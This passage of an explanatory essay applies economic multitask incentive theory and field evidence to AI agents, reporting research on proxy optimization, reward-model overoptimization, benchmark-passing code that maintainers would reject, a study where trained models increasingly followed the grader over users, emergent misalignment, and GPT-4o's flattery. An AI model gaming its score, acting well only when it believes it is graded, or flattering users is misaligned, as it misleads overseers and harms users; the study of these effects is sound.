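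The argument depends on the builder doing some work without a bonus. Otherwise he would build nothing for a fixed price, and a bonus for speed would get the firm only speed. Likewise, without the satisfaction term in her cost formula, the call handler would notice nothing about callers at any bonus rate, so the bank would have nothing to lose and should pay the full rate of 1. Economists could usually ignore effort made without a bonus in models with one task, because it didn't change the best contract, but it does change the contract when there are two tasks, because it is the effort the firm stands to lose.

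Proposition 1 is also an extreme case. If the builder minds every hour of work equally, whatever the task, even a one-penny bonus for speed will lead the builder to spend every hour on speed. Few jobs are like that, and in the call handler's example the shift is gradual. The proposition shows that a fixed wage can be sensible even when a good measure exists, but it doesn't show how much harm a typical bonus does.

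Several facts about contracts fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical stores owned by the same chains typically get no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to look after their stores because they own the stores' future value, while a manager with a large sales bonus might run a store down. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives on commission was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

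A firm can also protect unmeasured work by restricting what else its workers may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a salesperson on commission will get more freedom to run personal errands in office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. In this model, firms partly substitute rules for bonuses where results are hard to score. Jobs where discretion is most useful are often hard to score too, so these rules can limit discretion where it is most useful.

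These patterns show how firms write contracts, but not what would happen to unmeasured work if firms wrote them differently. It is hard to learn this from ordinary payroll data, because a firm that expects a bonus to do harm is less likely to pay one. Finding out requires introducing a bonus where there wasn't one.

### Good scores for the wrong calls

The two-task model assumes the score leaves out some of the work. A score can also reward the right behaviour in most cases and the wrong behaviour in a few. The economist George Baker modelled this problem in 1992. Suppose cutting a minute from a call saves the bank £1 on nine calls out of ten, but costs it £20 on the tenth, where a confused caller is moving money on a fraudster's instructions. A handler who can tell the calls apart and has no bonus might hurry the nine and take her time with the tenth, which saves the bank £9. If the bank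 pays her for every minute saved, she has a reason to hurry all ten, and if she does, the bank loses £11.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model also covers this case. Hurrying an ordinary call and hurrying a dangerous one are two kinds of effort, and the score adds them together. In both their model and Baker's, the remedy is a weaker bonus than the one-task theory would suggest. Both results hold even if the worker doesn't dislike risk.

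Workers can also put effort into manipulating their scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography students the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. If such manipulation wastes effort, the employer has another reason to keep the bonus small.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

A direct test of the theory needs a bonus for one part of the work and a way for researchers to observe another part that managers can't see. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. Their managers counted each person's output. The factories inspected at most 5% of the products for quality and kept no record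 of who had made them.

The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace it to its maker. After a baseline period, a randomly chosen half of the workers in each session got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was about 24% above average output, and the bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. The other half got a letter that thanked them for their hard work but offered no bonus. The groups swapped in the next round, usually the following day, so the researchers could compare each worker with herself. None of the workers knew about the experiment.

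Output rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with only the letter of thanks. Quality fell under the bonus, but the results differed sharply depending on the workers' ordinary pay.

| | Flat hourly pay (64 workers) | Piece-rate pay (62 workers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with thanks only, against baseline | +21.1% | +1.2% |
| Output with bonus, against baseline | +50.1% | +4.9% |
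| Defect rate at baseline | 1.90% | 0.132% |
| Defect rate with thanks only | 2.37% | 0.123% |
| Defect rate with bonus | 3.16% | 0.125% |

Among workers on flat pay, the average defect rate was about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter of thanks. Hong and colleagues put the increase at 97%, using a regression that compares each worker with herself over time. The size of that estimate is hard to interpret because workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours. The researchers therefore had to add a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logarithms, which can give a lot of weight to the difference between no defects and one. The simple averages are also imperfect, because they mix factories with different tasks and different numbers of hours. The researchers found the same pattern with the plain defect rate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than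 its size.

The bonus had no clear effect on quality for workers on piece rates. Hong and colleagues argue that it changed little because these workers were already close to their limit. Their theory predicts this only with an added assumption about how quickly extra effort becomes harder. The simpler formula in the call handler's example doesn't predict it, because raising the bonus rate by 0.5 cuts her effort on noticing by 0.33 whether the rate starts at 0 or at 0.5.

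The comparison between the two kinds of pay is also weaker than the rest of the experiment, because nobody assigned the pay systems at random. The piece-rate workers did different tasks from the workers on flat pay, and their defect rate was less than a tenth as high from the start. They also reached the target in only 31% of their bonus hours, against 87% for workers on flat pay, so they earned no bonus in most of those hours. The result therefore doesn't establish that piece-rate workers are immune to the multitask problem.

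Two other findings support the opposing view. The letter of thanks increased output, and the regression showed no significant change in defects, so working faster doesn't have to mean working carelessly. With the bonus, the extra output more than made up for the extra defects. A factory owner might reasonably accept that trade-off, as long as the faulty clocks don't drive away customers.

### Doctors, nursing homes and schools

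The largest relevant scheme began in 2004, when Britain's National Health Service tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to 146 indicators, such as whether they had recorded a patient's blood pressure. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined whether doctors then neglected work that the scheme didn't reward. The researchers used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it didn't. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years to spring 2003 and compared it with what doctors did later.

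In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their trend, and the unrewarded ones showed no overall change. By the third year, unrewarded tests and measurements, such as checking cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below trend overall, and seven of the nine were significantly below it. Unrewarded prescribing activities, most of which concerned avoiding unsafe drugs, were also below trend overall, but the individual results varied widely.

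Unrewarded care was still improving in absolute terms, but it fell short of the level projected from its earlier trend. Britain introduced the scheme everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group to show whether that trend would have continued without it. Six of the 23 rewarded activities had also fallen below their projections by the third year, which suggests that some of the projections were too optimistic. If so, part of the shortfall in unrewarded care was not caused by doctors shifting their attention.

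*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* by Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), a review of 30 studies, reports a median change in never-rewarded activities of zero after one year and 1.9 percentage points below trend after three. These figures come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so they are not additional evidence. The review also reports that three years after 31 activities lost their reward, the median one was 12.8 points below its expected level. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both the introduction and removal of rewards, the median gain three years after the reward began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9 points.

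Some of that loss probably reflects less complete records, since doctors may have kept doing things they no longer wrote down. But Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may also have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep quality up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out this effect because it treats the work people do willingly as fixed. If a bonus reduces that willingness, the model understates the damage, and removing the bonus won't undo it.

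In *Can you get what you pay for?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) compared Californian groups of doctors that were offered bonuses for clinical quality with groups in Oregon and Washington that were not. The British scheme had no such comparison group. The health insurer PacifiCare announced the Californian bonuses in 2002. It supplied about 15% of the Californian groups' revenue from insurers' fixed payments per patient. The next year it joined a coalition of insurers that supplied about 60%, and the average group's potential bonus grew roughly tenfold.

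Little changed under PacifiCare's bonuses alone. Under the coalition's bonuses, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 points in the first year and 6.0 in the second, relative to the northwestern groups, but the other rewarded measures showed no consistent gain. Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was initially unrewarded and fell 2.5 points behind the Northwest, then 5.3. When the coalition began rewarding it, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, small enough to be due to chance. Appropriate use of antibiotics, which nobody rewarded, fell about 4 points behind, but that estimate relies on only five northwestern groups. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the scheme produced neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption in care.

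The chlamydia result is evidence against the idea that improvements spill over. A reminder system that calls women in for one kind of screening could call them in for another at little extra cost. Mullen and colleagues expected such spillovers but didn't find them. The British evidence is more favorable to the idea. Ho and colleagues report that rewarding some activities for one group of patients improved the same activities for patients outside the scheme.

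Evidence on nursing homes is mixed. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative, a US disclosure policy, published scores for some aspects of care and not others. No one paid the homes for good scores, but they could expect to win or lose customers because of them. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that reported scores improved and unreported ones got worse. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they probably shifted attention away from unreported care rather than trying to save money. In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, she found that non-profit homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, so a charitable mission evidently didn't prevent the decline in unreported care.

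*Does information matter*, another study of the same policy, used the fact that some pilot states got the report cards before the rest. It found that the report cards generally had no relation to quality or customer demand, although homes with more competitors improved more. Lu found that customers did respond to the scores. This disagreement matters for the multitask explanation, because if customers ignored the scores, homes had little commercial reason to try to raise them.

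Researchers in Kenya tested the kind of scheme that Holmstrom and Milgrom had started from. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* describes a trial in 100 schools. In half of them, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes if the whole school did well in district exams. Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias report in *Teacher Incentives* that scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but their attendance and the homework they set stayed the same. The gains dropped off after the programme ended.

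The Kenyan result is an example of teaching to the test, but it isn't evidence of neglect, since scores on the other exams didn't fall. The teachers seem to have added exam practice without cutting back much on other work, at least not on anything the researchers recorded. Hong and colleagues cite a trial in India that also found no harm to unrewarded measures.

All these studies are limited to work that can be measured, because researchers had to measure unrewarded work to find out whether it declined. They studied things like thyroid tests and exam scores that happened to carry no reward, none of which are hard to measure in the way that kindness is. The closest evidence about care in the ordinary sense comes from a survey in which British patients reported slightly less continuity in whom they saw after the scheme began. Ho and colleagues also cite interviews in which many practice staff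 said that the indicators drew attention away from patients' own concerns. Interviews can't establish how much attention was lost, but they provide some evidence about it, which the medical records don't.

### What makes the loss large or small

People seem much less likely to neglect unrewarded work when others can trace it to them. Earlier researchers had offered output bonuses in one of the same Chinese factories, for tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to send in reports on time. The reports arrived sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew which referee had written them, were as good as before. The comments to authors, which were anonymous, became slightly shorter. In a well-known study of windscreen fitters on piece rates, workers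 had to refit any faulty windscreen at their own cost, which gave them a reason to be careful.

This helps explain why field studies often find small losses. In most of them, somebody could see the unrewarded work, and the workers expected to keep their jobs. The Chinese experiment deliberately removed that safeguard and found the clearest damage. Hard-to-measure work often lacks the safeguard already, so the mild results from doctors and teachers may be a poor guide to what happens to tacit duties that no manager sees.

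For unmeasured work to suffer, the tasks also have to compete for the same time. The Kenyan teachers could add practice sessions without cutting their other teaching, whereas a call handler with a queue can give the widow another ten minutes only by taking them from other calls, which lowers the count. The reward also has to be large enough to notice, both in absolute terms and compared with other rewards. In California the coalition rewarded proper asthma medication, but its other five measures all depended on identifying patients and scheduling visits. By the second year, asthma medication had fallen 8 points below its earlier trend. Mullen and colleagues suggest that groups moved effort to the better-rewarded kind of work, although compared with the Northwest, the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

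A study can also miss a loss if it measures too early. The British shortfall was absent after one year but visible after three, and the Chinese bonuses lasted a day. A firm that reviews a new target after one quarter could easily miss a similar loss.

A bank's telephone desk is close to the worst case by these standards. Time spent being patient with a confused caller directly reduces the time left for other calls, that patience rarely shows up in the figures, and much of it was probably never a response to pay. None of these studies looked at call centres, so this is a prediction from the theory and from other kinds of work. One inexpensive precaution would be to listen to 1% of the bank's 100,000 monthly calls. This would take about 167 hours, roughly one person's full-time work, and would cover around ten calls per handler. The Chinese factories inspected as much as 5% of their output,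 but workers could still be careless because nobody recorded who had made what.

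## Does an AI agent neglect what its score leaves out?

The call handler in the two-task model gives distressed callers some unpaid attention, but stops when offered a bonus for closing calls. An AI agent doing the same job gets no bonus, but it has a score. How it treats distressed callers depends on how hard its developers or the bank have pushed it to raise that score, and on how it would have treated them without one.

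### No wages and no risk

An AI agent needs no salary and has no reason to dislike an uncertain income, so the risk term drops out of the formula for the best bonus. That removes one reason for keeping incentives weak. The other reason, that counted work displaces uncounted work, can still apply. The handler's tasks compete because she gets tired, while an agent's tasks can compete for computing time, space in a reply or the caller's patience.

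Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, model an agent of this kind. Instead of a wage, the designer sets a reward function $R$ and a computing budget $E$, and the agent produces the output $x$ that solves

$$\max_x R(F(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + \dots + x_M \le E$$

Each $x_i$ is the amount of some quality in the output, and $F$ stands for the coarser features that the designer can describe in a prompt. Further constraints represent the limits of the model's abilities. A larger budget allows more output, but if no reward function can produce a certain mix of qualities on a small budget, none can on a large one. So if the bank can't describe what it wants from a call, more computing won't help by itself, but combining several copies of the model with different instructions sometimes will. One copy could deal with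 the lost card while another listens only for signs of distress.

Weak bonuses have no exact counterpart for such an agent. If it simply picks the action with the highest reward, halving every reward changes nothing. The closest equivalent is a penalty that developers often add in training for drifting away from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best behaviour under such a penalty as

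$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the chance that the starting model gives reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the chance after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model answers a bereaved caller kindly nine times in ten and curtly the tenth time. If both replies earn the same reward, training leaves those odds alone. If the curt reply earns more by an amount equal to $\beta$, the share of kind replies falls to 77%. If it earns more by $5\beta$, the share falls to 6%.

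A model's existing habits can therefore substitute for the handler's goodwill, but like that goodwill, they last only until they conflict with the score. The habits come from the human writing that the model first learned to imitate. People mostly write kindly to the bereaved, so an agent can pick up some human norms that nobody rewarded. How well these norms survive depends on the penalty and the length of training. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training reasoning models, omits the penalty.

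### Optimizing two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens if an agent without such habits optimizes an incomplete score. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and total value $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits what is possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall. The agent's score, called the proxy, depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

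If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor (Theorem 1). This holds for any proxy that is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use what that freed up to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system on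 revenue and engagement alone.

For example, suppose every floor is zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one route the agent could take, cutting the unscored attributes only when it has to.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
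| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent uses spare capacity, so nothing gets worse. Then it begins to trade diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, which raises the total until it reaches 20, the highest possible. After that the total falls and ends below where it started, but the score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress. Much of the damage comes at the end, when raising the score by its last 1% uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

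Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one AI model's ratings as the truth, trained other models to imitate them, and optimized a language model to score well with those imitating models. The imitated ratings kept rising after the true ratings began to fall. The two diverged less when the imitating models were trained on more data.

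In the worked example the total can't fall below 14.1, because the floors are at zero. Theorem 2 says when optimization can do unlimited harm. Its condition is that for every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than $u$. No gain in one attribute can then make up for an endless loss in another. The condition holds if and only if the following is true for every incomplete proxy, every missing attribute and every $u$: if the floor of that attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings total value down to $u$ or lower.

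An example of unlimited harm needs a constraint other than the sum of squares, because pushing an attribute further below zero raises its square and so leaves no extra room for the others. Suppose two attributes have total value $x + y$ and must satisfy $e^x + e^y \le 100$, and the score counts only $x$. If $y$ cannot fall below 0, the agent reaches a score of 4.595 and the total is 4.6. If $y$ can fall to −10, the agent reaches a score of 4.605 and the total is −5.4. The agent gives up ten units of $y$ to raise its score by 0.01, and a lower floor would make the trade worse.

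### When the theorems don't apply

Both theorems assume that the agent raises its score as far as it can. In the table, an agent that stopped at a score of 10 would have done as well as possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about fixed objectives that reward outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability to the right level gives valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to black out a city.

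A help desk agent can't do that much harm, but its limited ability may protect callers in the same way, and that protection would weaken as agents improve. Marklund and colleagues contrast outcome-based objectives with training that judges the actions themselves, such as training a model to imitate people. Training an agent to imitate good handlers doesn't reward it for finding faster ways to end calls. But it also gives the agent no way to become better than those handlers, so developers are unlikely to rely on imitation alone.

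The theorems also assume that every attribute competes for the same resources. Suppose that callers who get a clear explanation are less likely to ring back. Cutting the explanation then lowers the bank's resolution score, so the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works, and the agent has a reason to explain things clearly even though no metric measures clarity. This is the AI counterpart of a negative $C_{12}$, where one task makes the other easier. This effect is less likely to help the man who is sending his savings to a thief, because getting him off the line quickly doesn't lower the agent's score until he finds out.

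Finally, some unscored attributes don't matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reducing an attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake. For example, if the bank's score leaves out hold music and the agent removes the music, few callers will mind.

### Changing the score in time

The remedy in the model is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

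$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is the value of a little more of it divided by what it uses up. In the content example this is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the other two 0.08, so the designers are right to score revenue and engagement. By the time the system has reached (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the order has reversed, and they should score diversity and well-being instead.

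Theorem 3 shows that small improvements in the proxy also raise total value if the proxy covers the $J$ most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes nothing, meaning it cuts an unscored attribute only to raise a scored one. A person who checks often enough can make a series of these improvements. In the example, this leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), where all the sensitivities are equal. If the agent might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

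This remedy doesn't require a full score of everything. The bank only needs to know whether patience with grieving callers is currently worth more than cutting another ten seconds from the average call, and a manager who listens to some calls can probably judge that. But once patience is worth more, the bank has to add it to the score, and it may have no way to do so. It can then relax the call-time target or turn the agent off, but it can't direct the agent to be more patient. The manager also has to check often enough to catch changes in the agent. A manager who reviews the desk once a quarter could find that a new version has moved from the third row of the table to the last.

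### Code that passes the tests

Software offers the clearest comparison between an automatic score and expert judgement, because code can be both tested automatically and reviewed by programmers. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to fix 500 problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed such fixes to four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. They reviewed 265 fixes by five models that had passed the tests, and 31 that had failed. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI agent had written each one.

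The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even on that scale, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' fixes that passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers.

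Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests didn't score those things, so this fits the claim that an agent neglects what its score leaves out. Other rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else in the project. The tests were supposed to catch those failures, so these cases are a reason to write better tests but provide little evidence about neglect.

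The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. In the main analysis, success with maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than success on the tests. The difference drops to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if METR counts only models that led the field when they came out. In one of the three projects, the trend was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't reward, so a developer can evidently improve work that a particular score leaves out.

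The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and a new employee who hadn't seen the style guide might do no better. In the agents' favor, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to write. An earlier METR comparison on 18 much larger tasks, published in 2025, made no such allowance. METR's own staff reviewed the work of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that passed was ready to merge. Common faults included missing tests and documentation, and writing these is close to a programmer's tacit duties.

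Tests can also be too strict. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can reject correct solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. METR looked for this error in 27 problems and found it in one.

All of the models in METR's study are now more than a year old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR's newer evaluations track are also getting harder to measure. If so, better agents won't necessarily narrow the gap between what the score measures and what the work requires.

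### Epoch AI grades its own replacements

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a similar comparison outside software in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

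The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank, but a checklist is unlikely to include that question.

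*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round of tests in November, with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A firm that chose between them by that index would have missed a large difference in the quality of their work. But the result is also evidence against the idea that high scores come at the expense of everything else, since Fable 5.2 had a top benchmark score and still did much better than Astra on work the index doesn't measure.

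The models also ranked their own output above better human work. If a firm replaces expert judgement with a second AI model, that model may therefore approve of the faults that experts would catch.

Low marks from an expert don't always mean that an agent neglected something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a perfectly measurable target, in which agents had to invent a training technique that matched the gains from one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and reached at most 15% of those gains. The score left nothing important out, but the task was too hard for them. Some of the failures at Epoch probably have the same cause. Epoch has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

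### Training to please the grader

METR and Epoch did not set out to test whether training on scores makes agents neglect what the scores leave out. That requires comparing versions of a model from different points in its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to follow the grader.

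The model behaved more like the teacher who coaches pupils for the test than the builder who forgets about courtesy. It had become more inclined to do what it believed the grader wanted when somebody else wanted something different, which is more than indifference to what the score left out. An agent like this might be kind to callers if it believed a grader was listening for kindness, and less kind otherwise. A sample of graded calls would then make the help desk look better than it was, unless the agent couldn't tell which calls were being graded. The experiment differs from a real help desk, though, because released models do get safety training and the researchers deliberately created the conflict between grader and user.

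Training can also change behaviour that doesn't compete with the scored work for time or resources. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave hostile or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. So the effect on unscored behaviour seems to depend partly on what the rewarded behaviour implies about the agent. If a bank rewards an agent for fobbing callers off, the agent may also behave worse in its other work. Similarly, rewarding honest work might improve unscored behaviour.

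### Courtesy that no metric asked for

A chatbot will usually thank users for their question, explain its answer and suggest that they see a doctor, though few firms have a metric for any of this. If AI agents did only what raised their scores, they should have dropped these habits by now, but they have mostly kept them.

This is largely because developers train chatbots on human preferences as well as on tasks with checkable answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A rater who compares whole answers can reward tact without defining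 it or even noticing that tact was the reason. Raters therefore did score courtesy, as part of the whole answer. This is in effect subjective evaluation, on a larger scale than any manager could carry out.

Studies suggest that AI chatbots express empathy rather well. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know the source of each answer preferred the chatbot's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers on a website, and their replies averaged 52 words to the chatbot's 211. The result therefore partly shows that people in a hurry are curt, but call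 handlers are often in a hurry too.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of the two. In 13 of them, the chatbots got significantly higher empathy ratings than the professionals. The average advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. The studies compared only text, and the raters were often not the patients who had asked the questions.

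These ratings measure how caring a reply sounds, which is only part of what the widow needs. The bank's tacit duties also include noticing a problem that the caller hasn't mentioned and acting on it, but in most of these studies the patient had already written the problem down. A reply can also be worth less to people who know that an AI wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written responses and told some of them that a person had written theirs. Those people rated the responses as more empathic and supportive than did people who knew that an AI model had written them.

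Human approval is also a proxy, and developers can optimize for it too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after automatic evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. A user may also give high ratings to an agent that warmly helps him send his savings to a scammer.

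Many firms never train an agent themselves. A bank that buys a ready-made model gets one that is already polite and hasn't been trained to shorten calls. But the bank still chooses between models and writes the instructions. If it tries fifty versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the shortest calls, it is also optimizing the score, though far less thoroughly than training would. The version it keeps may well be one that politely ends calls too soon, such as a call from a widow who needs more time.

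## If agents take the measurable tasks, what happens to the rest of the job?

The theory that explains why measured work crowds out unmeasured work also gives a reason to welcome automation. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer dividing many small tasks between two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and less work. A bank does roughly this when it assigns balance queries and lost cards to an AI agent and leaves bereavement cases to people.

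### Why two different jobs are better

A worker who can move effort freely between tasks will neglect any task that pays less for the same effort, so all the tasks in one job have to pay at the same rate. But paying by a noisy measure carries a risk cost, as it did for the single call handler. For task $k$ this cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha_i^2\, n(k)$$

where $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $\alpha_i$ is the rate of pay in worker $i$'s job, and $n(k)$ is how noisy the measure is. Because the rate is squared, noise costs much less in a job with a low rate. A job with less work in it can have a low rate, since a worker who isn't tired needs less persuading to do a bit more. The employer therefore saves money by putting the noisy tasks together in the lighter job.

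Suppose there are twenty tasks, each needing a tenth of a unit of attention. Ten have a noise of 1 and ten have a noise of 9. The burden of a job is half the square of the total attention it takes, so the rate it needs equals that total. If each worker takes ten tasks, both need a rate of 1, and the risk costs add up to 100 (in units of $r/2$) however the tasks are divided. If one worker takes nine of the noisy tasks and the other takes the remaining eleven tasks, the rates become 0.9 and 1.1. The total risk cost falls to 0.81 × 81 + 1.21 × 19 = 88.6, while the total burden rises by only 1%. This is why, in Proposition 7, even identical workers get different jobs.

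Separating the tasks also stops them from competing for a worker's effort. Under the best bonus in the two-task example, the call handler put 0.33 units of effort into noticing how callers were. If an AI agent closes the calls and she gets a fixed wage, the same formulas give 1 unit, because she isn't trying to close more calls and is less tired.

The bank could still get the workload wrong. Once the easy calls are gone, it may fill a worker's shifts with distressing ones, whereas under Proposition 7 the person with the hard-to-measure tasks gets less work. In the model, a heavier job requires a higher rate of pay to keep the worker trying, and paying by results is most expensive for hard-to-measure tasks.

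Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model, which lets the employer group tasks in any way, "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". An employer could have one teacher teach basic skills in the morning and another teach higher-level thinking in the afternoon, or have one worker maintain a machine that somebody else runs. But an employer can't always separate quantity from quality, because a worker may be able to trade care for speed. The model also leaves out tasks that make other tasks easier, and it has each worker do the same tasks forever.

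These limits suggest that the division of labor could go wrong if the unmeasured duty was part of the measured task. It could also go wrong if the bank cuts the hours that automation frees, or if AI makes measured work more rewarding for the people who still do it.

### What the freed time is worth

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model what a worker does with the time that a machine saves. They start from a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of model, the qualities of a job's tasks are multiplied together, so one task done very badly ruins the whole product.

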